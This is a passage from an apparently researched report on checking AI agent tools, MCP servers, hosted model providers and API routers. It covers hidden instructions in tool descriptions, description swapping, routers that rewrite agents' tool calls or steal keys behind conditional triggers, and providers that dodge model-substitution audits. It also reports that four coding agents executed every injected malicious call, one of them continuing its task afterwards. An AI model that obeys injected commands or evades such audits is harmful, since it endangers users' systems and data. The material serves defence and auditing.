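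1 − (1 − 0.0993)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But tools on the same server aren't independent. Only 183 servers, 8.27% of the total, had three or more inconsistent tools, but they accounted for 60.3% of all cases, an average of about six each. The same people usually write all the tools on a server, using the same templates and habits. On servers with several mismatches, two thirds were of the server's most common subtype.

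The 65% figure is misleading because an agent's ten tools often come from one or two servers. The average server in the study had almost nine tools. If mismatches were independent, about 60% of servers that size would have at least one, but only 35% of all servers did. Differences in server size explain part of the gap, but most of it is probably because mismatches cluster on certain servers. With clustering, the average is still about one bad tool in ten, but fewer agents have any, and those that do tend to have several. An overseer who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check everything else on the same server.

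The study covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries run the same check on every submission and reject clear mismatches, which would require access to the source code.

### Read-only, destructive and other hints

MCP also has a more compact way to describe a tool. A server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to it:

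- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may delete or overwrite something. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same values is safe. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems. The default is true.

A client should therefore assume the worst about a tool that has no annotations. But the server writes the annotations itself, and nothing ensures that they match the code. When the annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server.

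A blog post from March describes how the hints can be used (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask before running a destructive one. An overseer can write rules based on the hints, for example to block tools that reach outside systems once the agent has read private data.

The maintainers warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. They add that annotations don't help a model resist instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. Each annotation also describes only one tool, although the danger often comes from a combination, such as one tool that reads private mail and another that can send data out. For a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. If a proposed annotation would be useful only when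 it is true, they consider it a contract, which something other than an annotation has to enforce.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source programs and software kits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Of those, 32 had no approval step, and seven asked for approval before ordinary calls whether or not the tool was marked destructive. Of the other two, one left the decision to ask to a language model, and Codex CLI, a coding agent, based it on the annotations.

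Servers seldom require confirmation either. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The developers of one server for mapping software turned its confirmation step off by default because they expected clients to handle confirmation. Server and client developers can each reasonably think that the other is responsible, in which case the user is not asked to confirm the action.

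Following the specification's cautious defaults would close most of this gap. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs the call would run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool not marked as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. Users would also be interrupted more often, because the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among tools that looked risky but were harmless. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that their servers label as safe. The study assumes that suppliers label their tools honestly, so these labels are mistakes, but a dishonest supplier could deliberately mislabel more tools.

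### What live servers reveal

Because the program on a remote server can differ from its published source code, researchers have started to contact live servers directly.

The largest of these surveys, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), examined what servers declare. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 remote servers in it for their tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. At least one annotation was present on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had filled in all four annotation fields on every one. Among the other tools, 47.2% had no annotation.

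Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so the share that can perform one could be much higher. They also show that even an accurate hint conveys little. A mail server could mark `send_email` as safe to repeat, but the annotation cannot specify which field, if any, prevents duplicates. The firm would have to work that out separately for each tool.

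Declarations also change over time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that tool descriptions and parameters changed frequently, and that the share of remote servers in its sample that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. An overseer can't look up the earlier wording in the official registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the registry's 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. The firm can compare today's description with last month's only if it kept a copy. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that no study has measured how often live tools need a new scan.

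A tool's behaviour can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) warns that a pinned version "does not pin behavior", and four of the 18 servers it tested did not respond consistently to repeated calls. Some variation is harmless, as when a weather tool returns updated weather data. A check that compares only outputs has to allow for harmless variation, which makes a small malicious change easier to miss.

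In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) went further and called the tools. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. The automated tests flagged 47 servers for problems such as instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description, or definitions that changed during a session. Padilla checked the 68 by hand but treats the automated counts as estimates. Of the 464 servers in one scan, 41.6% were missing from the next scan three days later, so an overseer who discovers a problem after a month may be unable to examine the server.

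Tool descriptions also leave out access control. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let any visitor retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers from a company's internal customer database. The researchers could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and all 119 had at least one security flaw. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of those used a fixed password or key instead, so the share open to anyone was lower.

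None of these surveys compared what live tools do with their descriptions, so there is no equivalent of the 9.93% figure for remote servers. An overseer could partly check this from outside by calling a tool with harmless inputs and looking at the replies. This would expose another tool in the Fudan study, which was described as providing weather forecasts but fetched exchange rates, and it would catch many overclaims. It would not expose the PDF converter if that ran remotely, because the converter would still return the text as promised.

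### Deciding in advance which servers and tools to allow

An overseer that can't verify the descriptions can at least limit how many it depends on. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for this from Enclawed, which makes security software for agents. Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's tool server for Gmail. The usual set-up would have given the agent's model every tool the server offered, including any that could delete mail. The system adds a check on the overseer's side without changing MCP's messages.

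The check starts with a signed statement that the supplier publishes at a fixed web address. It names the server, its publisher and a clearance level, meaning how sensitive the data may be that the server handles. In one of the built-in scales, the levels run from public through internal and confidential to several restricted grades. Before the first tool call, the agent's host program goes through these steps and refuses the connection at the first failure:

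1. It fetches the statement and checks that it is well formed and concerns an MCP server.
2. It checks that the statement has a signature and names the key behind it.
3. It looks for this key on the overseer's own list of trusted keys.
4. It checks that the key has not expired.
5. It checks that the overseer lets this key vouch for the clearance level in the statement.
6. It verifies the signature.
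7. It checks that the server's level is at least as high as the call requires.
8. If the statement lists particular hosts, it checks that the server's host is among them.

Step 5 prevents a supplier with a key for internal data from gaining clearance for confidential data by signing a statement that claims it. Metere added step 8 after tests showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine statement copied from a different server. Enclawed's less strict edition only warns about a failure, and the host program controls whether to continue.

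Even after a server passes these steps, the agent can use only the tools on a closed list that the overseer keeps for that server. The host refuses any other tool name before sending anything over the network. The list for Gmail includes `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. With a list like this and no tool for sending, the design firm's agent could prepare an invoice, but a person would have to send it. A shorter list also means fewer descriptions that could be wrong. Under the same rough assumption of independence, cutting ten tools to three lowers the chance of at least one mismatch from 65% to 27%.

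For Gmail, however, most of the eight steps have nothing to check, because Google publishes no such statement. Metere says that public tool servers generally don't, because there is no standard for one, and wants MCP to adopt this format. For now, Enclawed signs a file that names Google's address and the permitted tools, and the host uses it instead of checking a statement from the server. The signature proves that Enclawed approved the connection, but Google itself provides only its ordinary TLS certificate.

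In a live test with Google's server, the system used its closed list to pass a permitted call and stop one that was not on the list. In a larger test, it refused all 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged statements that a small language model produced. These refusals are not very surprising, because the system accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted key to sign with. The larger test is good evidence that the system's checks have no obvious gap, but it did not examine how permitted tools behave.

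Metere concedes that an admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. Despite the word "attested", nobody inspects the server's code, and the statement doesn't show which program is running, whereas remote attestation would. The system also doesn't examine the data that passes through an approved connection. A tool could gain new side effects after admission and keep its name. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, which would store each tool's definition at first use and compare later definitions with it. The monitor could catch a new description or input field, but not new code behind the old description. If a supplier began to keep a copy of every email that `search_threads` returned, the host would still find the tool's name on its list and allow the call.

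## Checking a model provider from outside: hosted tools and substituted models

Enclawed's host program could compare every tool call with a closed list because each call passed through it. Calls to hosted tools never pass through the design firm's software, so the firm has only the model provider's account of them. According to *Server tools*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the customer sees each call and its result in the response but does not run the call. A single request can lead to several searches before the firm's program receives an answer.

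These accounts are fairly detailed, but they leave some things out.

### What comes back from search and code execution

Suppose the firm's agent searches the web for a customer's new billing address. With Claude, the response contains the search query and each result's web address, title and date of last update. Anthropic's *Web search tool* also includes the content of each result, but encrypted so that the firm can't read it. If the conversation continues, the firm has to send this content back unchanged, and Anthropic rejects the request if anyone has altered it. The firm can read only a quotation of up to 150 characters from the content for each citation in the answer.

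In newer versions of the tool, Claude by default writes a program that runs the searches and filters the results before the model reads them. The response shows these searches too, unless the customer omits them. Omitting them shortens the response, but the overseer loses the record of what the agent searched for.

OpenAI labels each step its GPT models take on the web as a search, the opening of a page or a search within a page. The record of a search usually includes the queries. On request, the API also returns a complete list of the addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Image searches are the only kind for which OpenAI describes a way to retrieve raw results.

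Code execution leaves a better record. If the agent must add up a year's invoices, the model can write a program for the provider to run in an isolated container. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* returns each command with its output, any error messages and a number showing whether it succeeded. The firm receives a file only if Claude saved it in a particular folder. Other files stay in the container, and the firm can reopen it for 30 days to ask for them.

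OpenAI's version requires more attention from the overseer. Customers have to request the output of the model's Python code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* warns that a container expires after 20 minutes without use and that its data is then permanently discarded. OpenAI strongly recommends that customers store all data related to the tool on their own systems. An overseer who first checks a strange total the next morning will find only some metadata about the container, unless the firm saved the rest.

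### When the provider calls someone else's tool server

Both companies also let their models use third-party tool servers. The provider then acts as the MCP client, so a call that emails an invoice goes from the provider's systems to the mail service. Both companies return the tool's name, the values the model filled in and the server's output.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on approvals. By default, OpenAI asks for the customer's approval before sharing any data with an outside server, and each approval covers one call. Customers can switch this off for some tools or for a whole server, and OpenAI's quick-start example does so for a public documentation server. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes no approval for single calls. Every tool on a connected server is available by default, and the customer can allow or block tools by name. If a person should confirm changes, Anthropic recommends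 blocking the tools that make them, so the firm would have to send the approved email some other way.

Anthropic has added a beta feature that lets a customer pin a server's tool list. The model then receives the tool names, descriptions and input formats in the customer's copy, even if the server has since changed them. This prevents the description-swapping attack that Schneider describes, but it doesn't prevent changes to the server's code.

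OpenAI disclaims responsibility for outside servers, which it has not verified and which operate under their own terms. A malicious server can steal anything that enters the model's context. OpenAI advises customers to use a server run by the service itself, such as the payment company Stripe's, and to be wary of intermediaries that pass requests on. Anthropic's *Remote MCP servers* tells customers to review the documentation of each server they want to use, which helps only if the documentation is accurate.

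Retention rules depend on the tool and on the customer's contract. If the customer has storage switched on, OpenAI keeps logs of data sent to outside servers for 30 days. By default, it also keeps abuse-detection logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their content. Anthropic's zero retention doesn't cover code execution, web searches that use filtering, or its connector for outside servers. OpenAI allows zero retention with outside servers, but the data each server receives is subject to that server's own rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* notes another exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

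Zero retention protects the firm's customers, but it makes a later investigation harder. If the provider has deleted its logs, the firm's copy of the response may be the only record left.

### Which parts the firm could check

| What the provider reports | What the firm could do without the provider's help | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Open the listed pages and look for the quotations | What the pages contained at the time, and which other text the model read |
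| Code execution | Run the same program on the same files | Whether anyone kept a copy of the files |
| Call to an outside tool server | Compare the report with the server's log, if it can get one | What the server did after receiving the call |
| Approval before a call | Look in the same log for calls that nobody approved | Whether the provider shared the data with anyone else |
| Deletion of data | Nothing | Whether it happened |

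Code execution is the easiest hosted tool to check. Anthropic's containers have no internet access, and its documentation lists the installed software, so the firm could rerun the program in a similar container. If the totals match, it hardly matters whether Anthropic ran the code.

The firm could keep its own log of calls to outside tool servers by running a gateway and giving the provider the gateway's address. The gateway would record each call and forward it to the mail service. The firm could then find any calls that went through the gateway but were missing from the provider's report. OpenAI also offers a tunnel to tool servers on a customer's private network, where the firm would control the server and its log.

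When a customer downloads an image, video or audio file that Claude produced in the container, Anthropic attaches a signed statement in a standard format called C2PA. The statement includes Anthropic's name and the time, and anyone can check the signature with free software. But it records only that Claude provided the file and "may have created or modified the file contents". Anthropic doesn't sign PDFs or office documents, so the firm's invoice would have no signature.

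### Is it the model the firm pays for?

The firm also can't see which model wrote a reply. A provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model, such as a smaller one from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, an unrelated model, or a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. A substitution isn't always fraud, since a provider with overloaded machines might send some requests to a different version for a while.

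Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a statistical test. A language model usually has no single fixed reply to a prompt. For a prompt x, it gives each possible reply y a probability, written P(y|x). Let P_spec be the distribution of the advertised model and P_actual the distribution of whatever the provider runs. The auditor tests

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x in the chosen mix

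against

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some x in the mix

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider is honest and serves the advertised model. The auditor can only compare samples of the provider's replies with samples of the advertised model's, so it will sometimes accuse an honest provider or miss a substitution. It also needs a trustworthy source of the advertised model's replies. If that model's weights are published, the auditor can run its own copy.

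Crude substitutions are fairly easy to detect. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, a program trained to recognise models by their writing style told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. Standard tests help too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.8%.

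Asking the model what it is works less well. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned usually named only a model family and a developer. Direct questions about size or quantisation got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which defeated this check in most cases.

Quantised models were much harder to detect. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish four models from eight quantised versions of them, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Exam scores barely changed either. The quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.8% on MMLU, and on a set of difficult science questions it scored 33.2%, against 29.6% for the original. A customer might reasonably not mind a substitute this good, but it still wouldn't be the model they were paying for.

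A more sensitive method compares whole sets of replies using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Take replies a and a′ from the provider and b and b′ from the auditor's own copy of the model, and let k count the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). Then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E is an average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. In a finite sample it is never exactly zero, so the auditor mixes the two sets, splits them again at random and recalculates, here 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original one, the auditor rejects H₀.

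For smaller models, this test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, and often close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. It did better on larger models, until the researchers made the provider mix its replies. If a share s of them comes from the substitute, the auditor sees

P_mixed = (1 − s) · P_spec + s · P_alt

The test's detection rate fell to about 5% when the provider used a quantised model for one request in five (s = 0.2).

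A provider can also try to recognise audits. It can send likely test prompts, such as well-known exam questions or "What model are you?", to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. New prompts that resemble ordinary work make audits harder to recognise.

Even an honest provider's replies don't exactly match those from an auditor's own copy of the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, with random sampling turned off. None of the replies matched exactly. Different processors and software produce small numerical differences, which can change a token, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

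Log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, gave the strongest signal. They change even when the weights change only slightly, but they also vary somewhat with hardware and software, and testers can use them only if the provider discloses them. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers the study surveyed, including Anthropic, disclosed none. OpenAI supplies them on request. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined provider. They consider enclaves the most robust alternative, if providers agree to use them.

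### A secret mark in the reasoning summary

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, ask for some cooperation from the provider, but only in advance. Many services hide a model's full reasoning and show a short summary of it next to the answer. The researchers' system, SUMMARK, puts a watermark in that summary:

1. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens, G_m, for each model m that the provider offers.
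2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use tokens from G_m more often than usual. The provider switches it on only when writing summaries.
3. Later, the auditor takes a summary s of T tokens and counts how many belong to the claimed model's set. This count is C_m(s).
4. It converts the count to a score, using the mean μ_m and standard deviation σ_m from earlier summaries of the same model:

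Z_m(s) = (C_m(s) − μ_m(T)) / σ_m(T)

A score outside the range calibrated for the claimed model is evidence against the provider's claim. The auditor can also calculate the score for every registered model and see which fits best. Zhang and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably detected changes of model family and size, with few false alarms and almost no change in the quality of the answers. SUMMARK treats a quantised version as the same model, so its main test does not cover quantisation, the most tempting substitution for a provider. Detection was also less reliable when another model had rewritten the summary.

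The larger weakness is that the mark is in the summary, not in the answer the firm relies on. A provider could use a cheap model for the answer and the advertised model for the summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows where the summary came from, and that linking the summary to the answer requires something more.

### Why an honest change of settings can look like fraud

All these tests compare the service with one reference version of the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison for coding agents, where the provider controls much more than the weights. The provider may switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, change how randomly the model picks words, add its own instructions or use an official lower-precision version. The model is still the one the customer ordered, but its output distribution has changed, so a good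 test will report that it differs from the reference.

To measure the problem, the researchers honestly served Qwen3.5-27B, a model with published weights, in nine ordinary configurations. Each of six existing audit methods wrongly flagged at least some of these honest services. With reasoning switched off, three of the methods, including the maximum mean discrepancy test, flagged the provider in every audit.

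The researchers' own evidence had the same problem when they compared it only with the default configuration, which led them to wrongly accuse honest services in 68.6% of audits. When they accepted a match with any of the nine configurations, the rate fell to 1.4%. For the seven other models in the study, comparing with the default alone gave false accusation rates from 5.6% to 86.8%, and the wider comparison gave rates from 0% to 7.1%.

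Collecting more evidence makes the single comparison worse. For the models with published weights, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the auditor ran four batches of tasks instead of one. A larger sample makes a real difference easier to detect, and there is one here even though the model is the same.

The auditor also cannot ignore small differences. On a standardised scale, three honest configurations were between 4.6 and 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the model were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest configurations accepted all three altered versions. With that tolerance, the auditor detected 26.3% of all substitutes for Qwen3.5-27B.

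CertClaim, the method Lu and colleagues propose, changes the question to whether any permitted configuration can explain what the auditor saw. It works as follows:

1. The auditor lists the configurations the provider may use, based on public information such as the developer's recommended settings. This gives six to nine per model.
2. It runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each configuration and records the agent's habits, such as how it moves between editing and testing and how many calls it makes.
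3. It gives similar tasks to the service under audit, using its own agent software, and also sends some separate test prompts.
4. For each configuration g, it combines all the evidence into one p-value, p_g, which is small if g explains the evidence badly.
5. It rejects the provider's claim only if the largest p_g is 0.05 or less, so that every configuration has failed.

CertClaim requires all the evidence to fit a single configuration of the genuine model. A substitute might have the coding habits of the genuine model with reasoning off and the word choices of the genuine model with reasoning on. It could pass if each kind of evidence were tested separately, but CertClaim would reject it.

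CertClaim kept the rate of false accusations statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, while the best older method did so in 12. With the threshold set to allow 1% false accusations, CertClaim detected the substitute in an average of 97.0% of audits where the model had been swapped. It did worst on Devstral, a coding model, when the substitute was Devstral blended with a little of its predecessor.

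One audit needs only six runs of the agent, plus the separate prompts, but the preparation takes between 144 and 864 runs per model, because each of the six to nine configurations needs 4 to 16 batches of six runs. A marketplace or regulator could spread that work over many customers, but the design firm probably wouldn't do it. The list of configurations also has to be right, because the guarantee against false accusations covers only the settings on it. A provider that later introduces a legitimate new setting could be falsely accused again.

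The method has a more basic limit for closed models. Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT or Claude, so Lu and colleagues collect their reference replies from the developer's own service. Comparing against those replies can expose a reseller or API router that substitutes a cheaper model. According to the paper, other researchers have already observed such substitution on commercial gateways. But the method can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic is serving the model it advertises, because the auditor would be comparing the company's service with itself. An auditor who saved old replies could tell that something had changed, but not whether it was the model or a setting.

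### Side effects that leave the reply unchanged

Suppose a provider passes every one of these tests. The firm would have good evidence about the model and almost none about what else the provider did with its data. Let z stand for everything the provider does besides replying, such as keeping the prompt or sending it to another company. The provider's full behaviour is P(y, z|x), but the auditor observes only

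P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y, z|x)

which adds up all the possibilities for z. One provider might delete every invoice and another might sell them, and if both run the same model with the same settings, their replies have the same distribution. More samples don't help. Lu and colleagues prove a related result for substituted models: if a substitute leaves the evidence unchanged, a test that keeps false accusations below 5% will catch it at most 5% of the time.

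These audits also describe a service over many requests. If the agent put the wrong bank details on invoice 1047, the overseer would want to know which model handled that request and what the hosted tools did. A clean audit the week before makes a substitution less likely but can't rule one out for that request.

### Letting outside evaluators in

People with access to a provider's internal systems could look for things that don't appear in its replies. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider's logs and execution records can give stronger evidence than tests of its outputs. But outside auditors may not be able to get these records, and access can conflict with privacy, safety or trade secrets. A provider that gives evaluators access will therefore probably want a say in what they examine and publish.

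The right to publish matters a great deal because customers can't repeat the evaluators' work. If a company could block a critical report, customers couldn't tell its silence from a clean result. Letting the company redact only confidential details would be less of a concern, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement that the redactions hide nothing important. Even an unredacted report can leave questions unexamined if its scope is narrow.

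A good report would give the design firm a reason to trust the provider's general practices, but it would not replace a record of the firm's own calls.

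## An intermediary that can rewrite an agent's commands, and one sealed in secure hardware

If the design firm's agent reaches a model provider through an API router, it can receive commands that the model never wrote, even when the provider is honest. A router gives developers access to many models with one account and one key, and lets them switch providers when one fails. Some developers also use routers to reach providers that don't serve their country. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, report more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM, the main open-source router, from Docker's public library alone.

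### Why a router can read and change everything

TLS protects data only as far as the end of a connection, and here the agent's connection ends at the router. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the path of a request:

1. The agent connects to the router's address, which the firm has entered in its settings, and sends the conversation and the tool descriptions.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the firm's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider and adds that account's key.
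3. It opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider.
4. The provider's reply comes back to the router, which decrypts it, counts the tokens for billing and encrypts it again for the agent.

The router can read the conversation without breaking any encryption, and the agent can't tell whether the reply it gets is the one the provider sent.

Suppose the model writes a correct `send_email` call with the firm's bank details in the invoice, and the router replaces the account number. The firm's client receives a well-formed call, logs it and passes it to the mail service. Comparing the firm's log with the mail service's would have exposed postmark-mcp, but it would miss this change because both logs contain the wrong account number. Only the provider and the router had the original call.

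A router also receives more data than a tool server, which gets only the calls meant for it. The router receives the whole conversation, including the results of every other tool and any passwords in them, and can copy these without changing anything.

### What 428 routers did

To find out how often routers abuse this position, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the test in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that involved shell commands, package installations and file changes. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network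 connections, file changes and programs. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs.

The researchers also baited the traffic with Amazon cloud keys whose use they could monitor, and with the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, changed a tool call so that it ran an attacker's command or installed an attacker's package. Someone used the planted Amazon keys sent through 17 of the free routers. One free router led to the theft of the ether, worth less than $50.

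The true numbers could be higher, because a router that stored a password to be sold a year later would have gone undetected. One bad router out of 28 is too few to show whether paying makes any difference. The sample came from the cheap end of the market, mostly from Chinese-language sources, and left out routers sold to large companies. The sample is good evidence that the abuse happens, but it doesn't give a rate for the industry.

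### Attacks that wait for the right user

Two of the nine routers attacked only under certain conditions. One did not attack during the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only for projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent appeared to be running in "YOLO mode", in which it carries out commands without asking for approval.

Conditions like these can defeat any fixed set of tests. Let T be the set of requests that trigger the attack and Q(T) the chance that one of the tester's requests belongs to it. If the tester sends n requests independently, the chance that all of them miss the attack is

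(1 − Q(T))ⁿ

A router that changes 1% of requests at random will go undetected in 100 tests about 37% of the time, and in 300 tests about 5% of the time. But if every test uses a Python project and the router attacks only Rust and Go projects, testers will miss the attack however many requests they send. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that routers they counted as harmless may have had triggers that their tests never activated.

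An honest router can also cause harm if it passes requests to a dishonest one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that users typically configure only the first router and can't see the rest of the path. To study this, Liu and colleagues put badly secured relays online as decoys. Other people connected these to working routes, and the decoys carried 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which contained 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a simple change to a command would have been enough to make it run something harmful.

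If the firm ran its own router, it would not have to trust an outside operator, but it would still have to trust the software. In March 2026, attackers released versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Crosley also describes a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM's developers fixed it in August.

### Defences on the user's side

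Liu and colleagues built a malicious router of their own and tested three defences that need no help from the provider. Crosley gives the results:

| Defence | Changed command | Swapped package name | Attack under certain conditions | Harmless commands stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block downloads from unlisted sites and installation of unlisted packages | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
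| Flag tool calls that look unusual | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Keep an append-only log | None blocked | None blocked | None blocked | None |

The first defence works very well against attackers who don't know about it, but those who do can get around it. When the researchers placed the malicious file on a permitted site, or put a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later, the attack succeeded every time. The log can't prevent an attack, but it can help the firm find out afterwards which sessions and passwords went through a bad router. All these figures come from artificial examples that the researchers generated.

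### Do agents carry out the altered commands?

A changed tool call does no harm if the agent refuses it. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would refuse such calls. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing bad packages. They recorded ordinary runs of three programming tasks, then replayed the model's replies through their own router, inserting one malicious call per run.

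The router changed the replies in four increasingly subtle ways. It replaced the whole reply, inserted a malicious call into the genuine one, rewrote the surrounding explanation to match the inserted call, or generated a new reply that blended the genuine answer with the attack. Each agent received 1,200 malicious calls of each kind and blocked none.

More cautious settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but a prompt to the model enforces this, and a router can insert its own call after the model has answered. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but in this test the review request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues didn't test the mode in which a person approves each action, so the result doesn't show whether human approval would help.

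The attacks would have been easy to overlook. For two of the four models tested in Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point, and for the other two it fell by about seven. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in a code-checking tool when the router made it download and run a stranger's script. The agent then continued with the task.

The researchers also tried two outside defences on Claude Code. A list of permitted sites and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had changed the reply. A separate model that reviewed calls over a direct connection to its provider stopped 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls blocked by the list and 9% to 53% of those blocked by the reviewer models.

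The list did much worse here than in the earlier study because many of these attacks, such as writing a bug into a file, don't involve an unlisted site or package. The exact percentages depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose, and each attack ran only once per task. The zero for the agents' own protections is more informative because it was the same for all four agents in every setting tested.

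All these defences check the call that arrives without having the original for comparison. If the provider signed each tool call, the agent could reject an altered one. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this. Signing the reply would also not stop the router from reading the request, so the firm's passwords would still be exposed.

### How remote attestation works

Another approach lets the firm check the router's program before sending it anything. The program runs in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Encryption and isolation alone don't show a remote user which program is inside, so the hardware must also provide evidence of that.

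Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, set out the standard roles. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier compares it with known good values, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Here the enclave is the attester, and the firm's own software can take both of the other roles. The check goes like this:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into it. This hash is the measurement, m.
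2. The firm's client sends a nonce, n, a random value that it has never used before.
3. The enclave has a certificate for its encrypted connection. It hashes this certificate and gives the result, h, to the hardware together with n.
4. The hardware signs all three values with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer: quote = Sign(m, n, h)
5. The client checks the signature and confirms that the enclave isn't running in debugging mode, which would let the machine's owner look inside.
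6. It checks that m equals the expected measurement m*, that n is the value it just sent, and that h matches the certificate on the connection it is using.
7. Only then does it send the request.

The nonce prevents the router's operator from reusing an old quote. The certificate hash is meant to stop the operator from showing a quote from a genuine enclave while the client is connected to something else.

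This last protection may be weaker than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a quote to a connection. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

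The client also needs to know m*. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions so that the client's owner can read the code, build the program and compute its hash. If the operator only announced m*, the client could confirm that the operator was running the program it claimed to run, but not what that program did. The build must be reproducible, meaning that it gives exactly the same file every time, because a single changed byte changes the measurement.

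### AEGIS, a router that can't read what it forwards

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, which applies this check to an API router. A complete router is a large program that changes often, so few users could read all of it. AEGIS therefore puts only the forwarding code in the enclave. The operator's ordinary computer, the host, still handles customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider.

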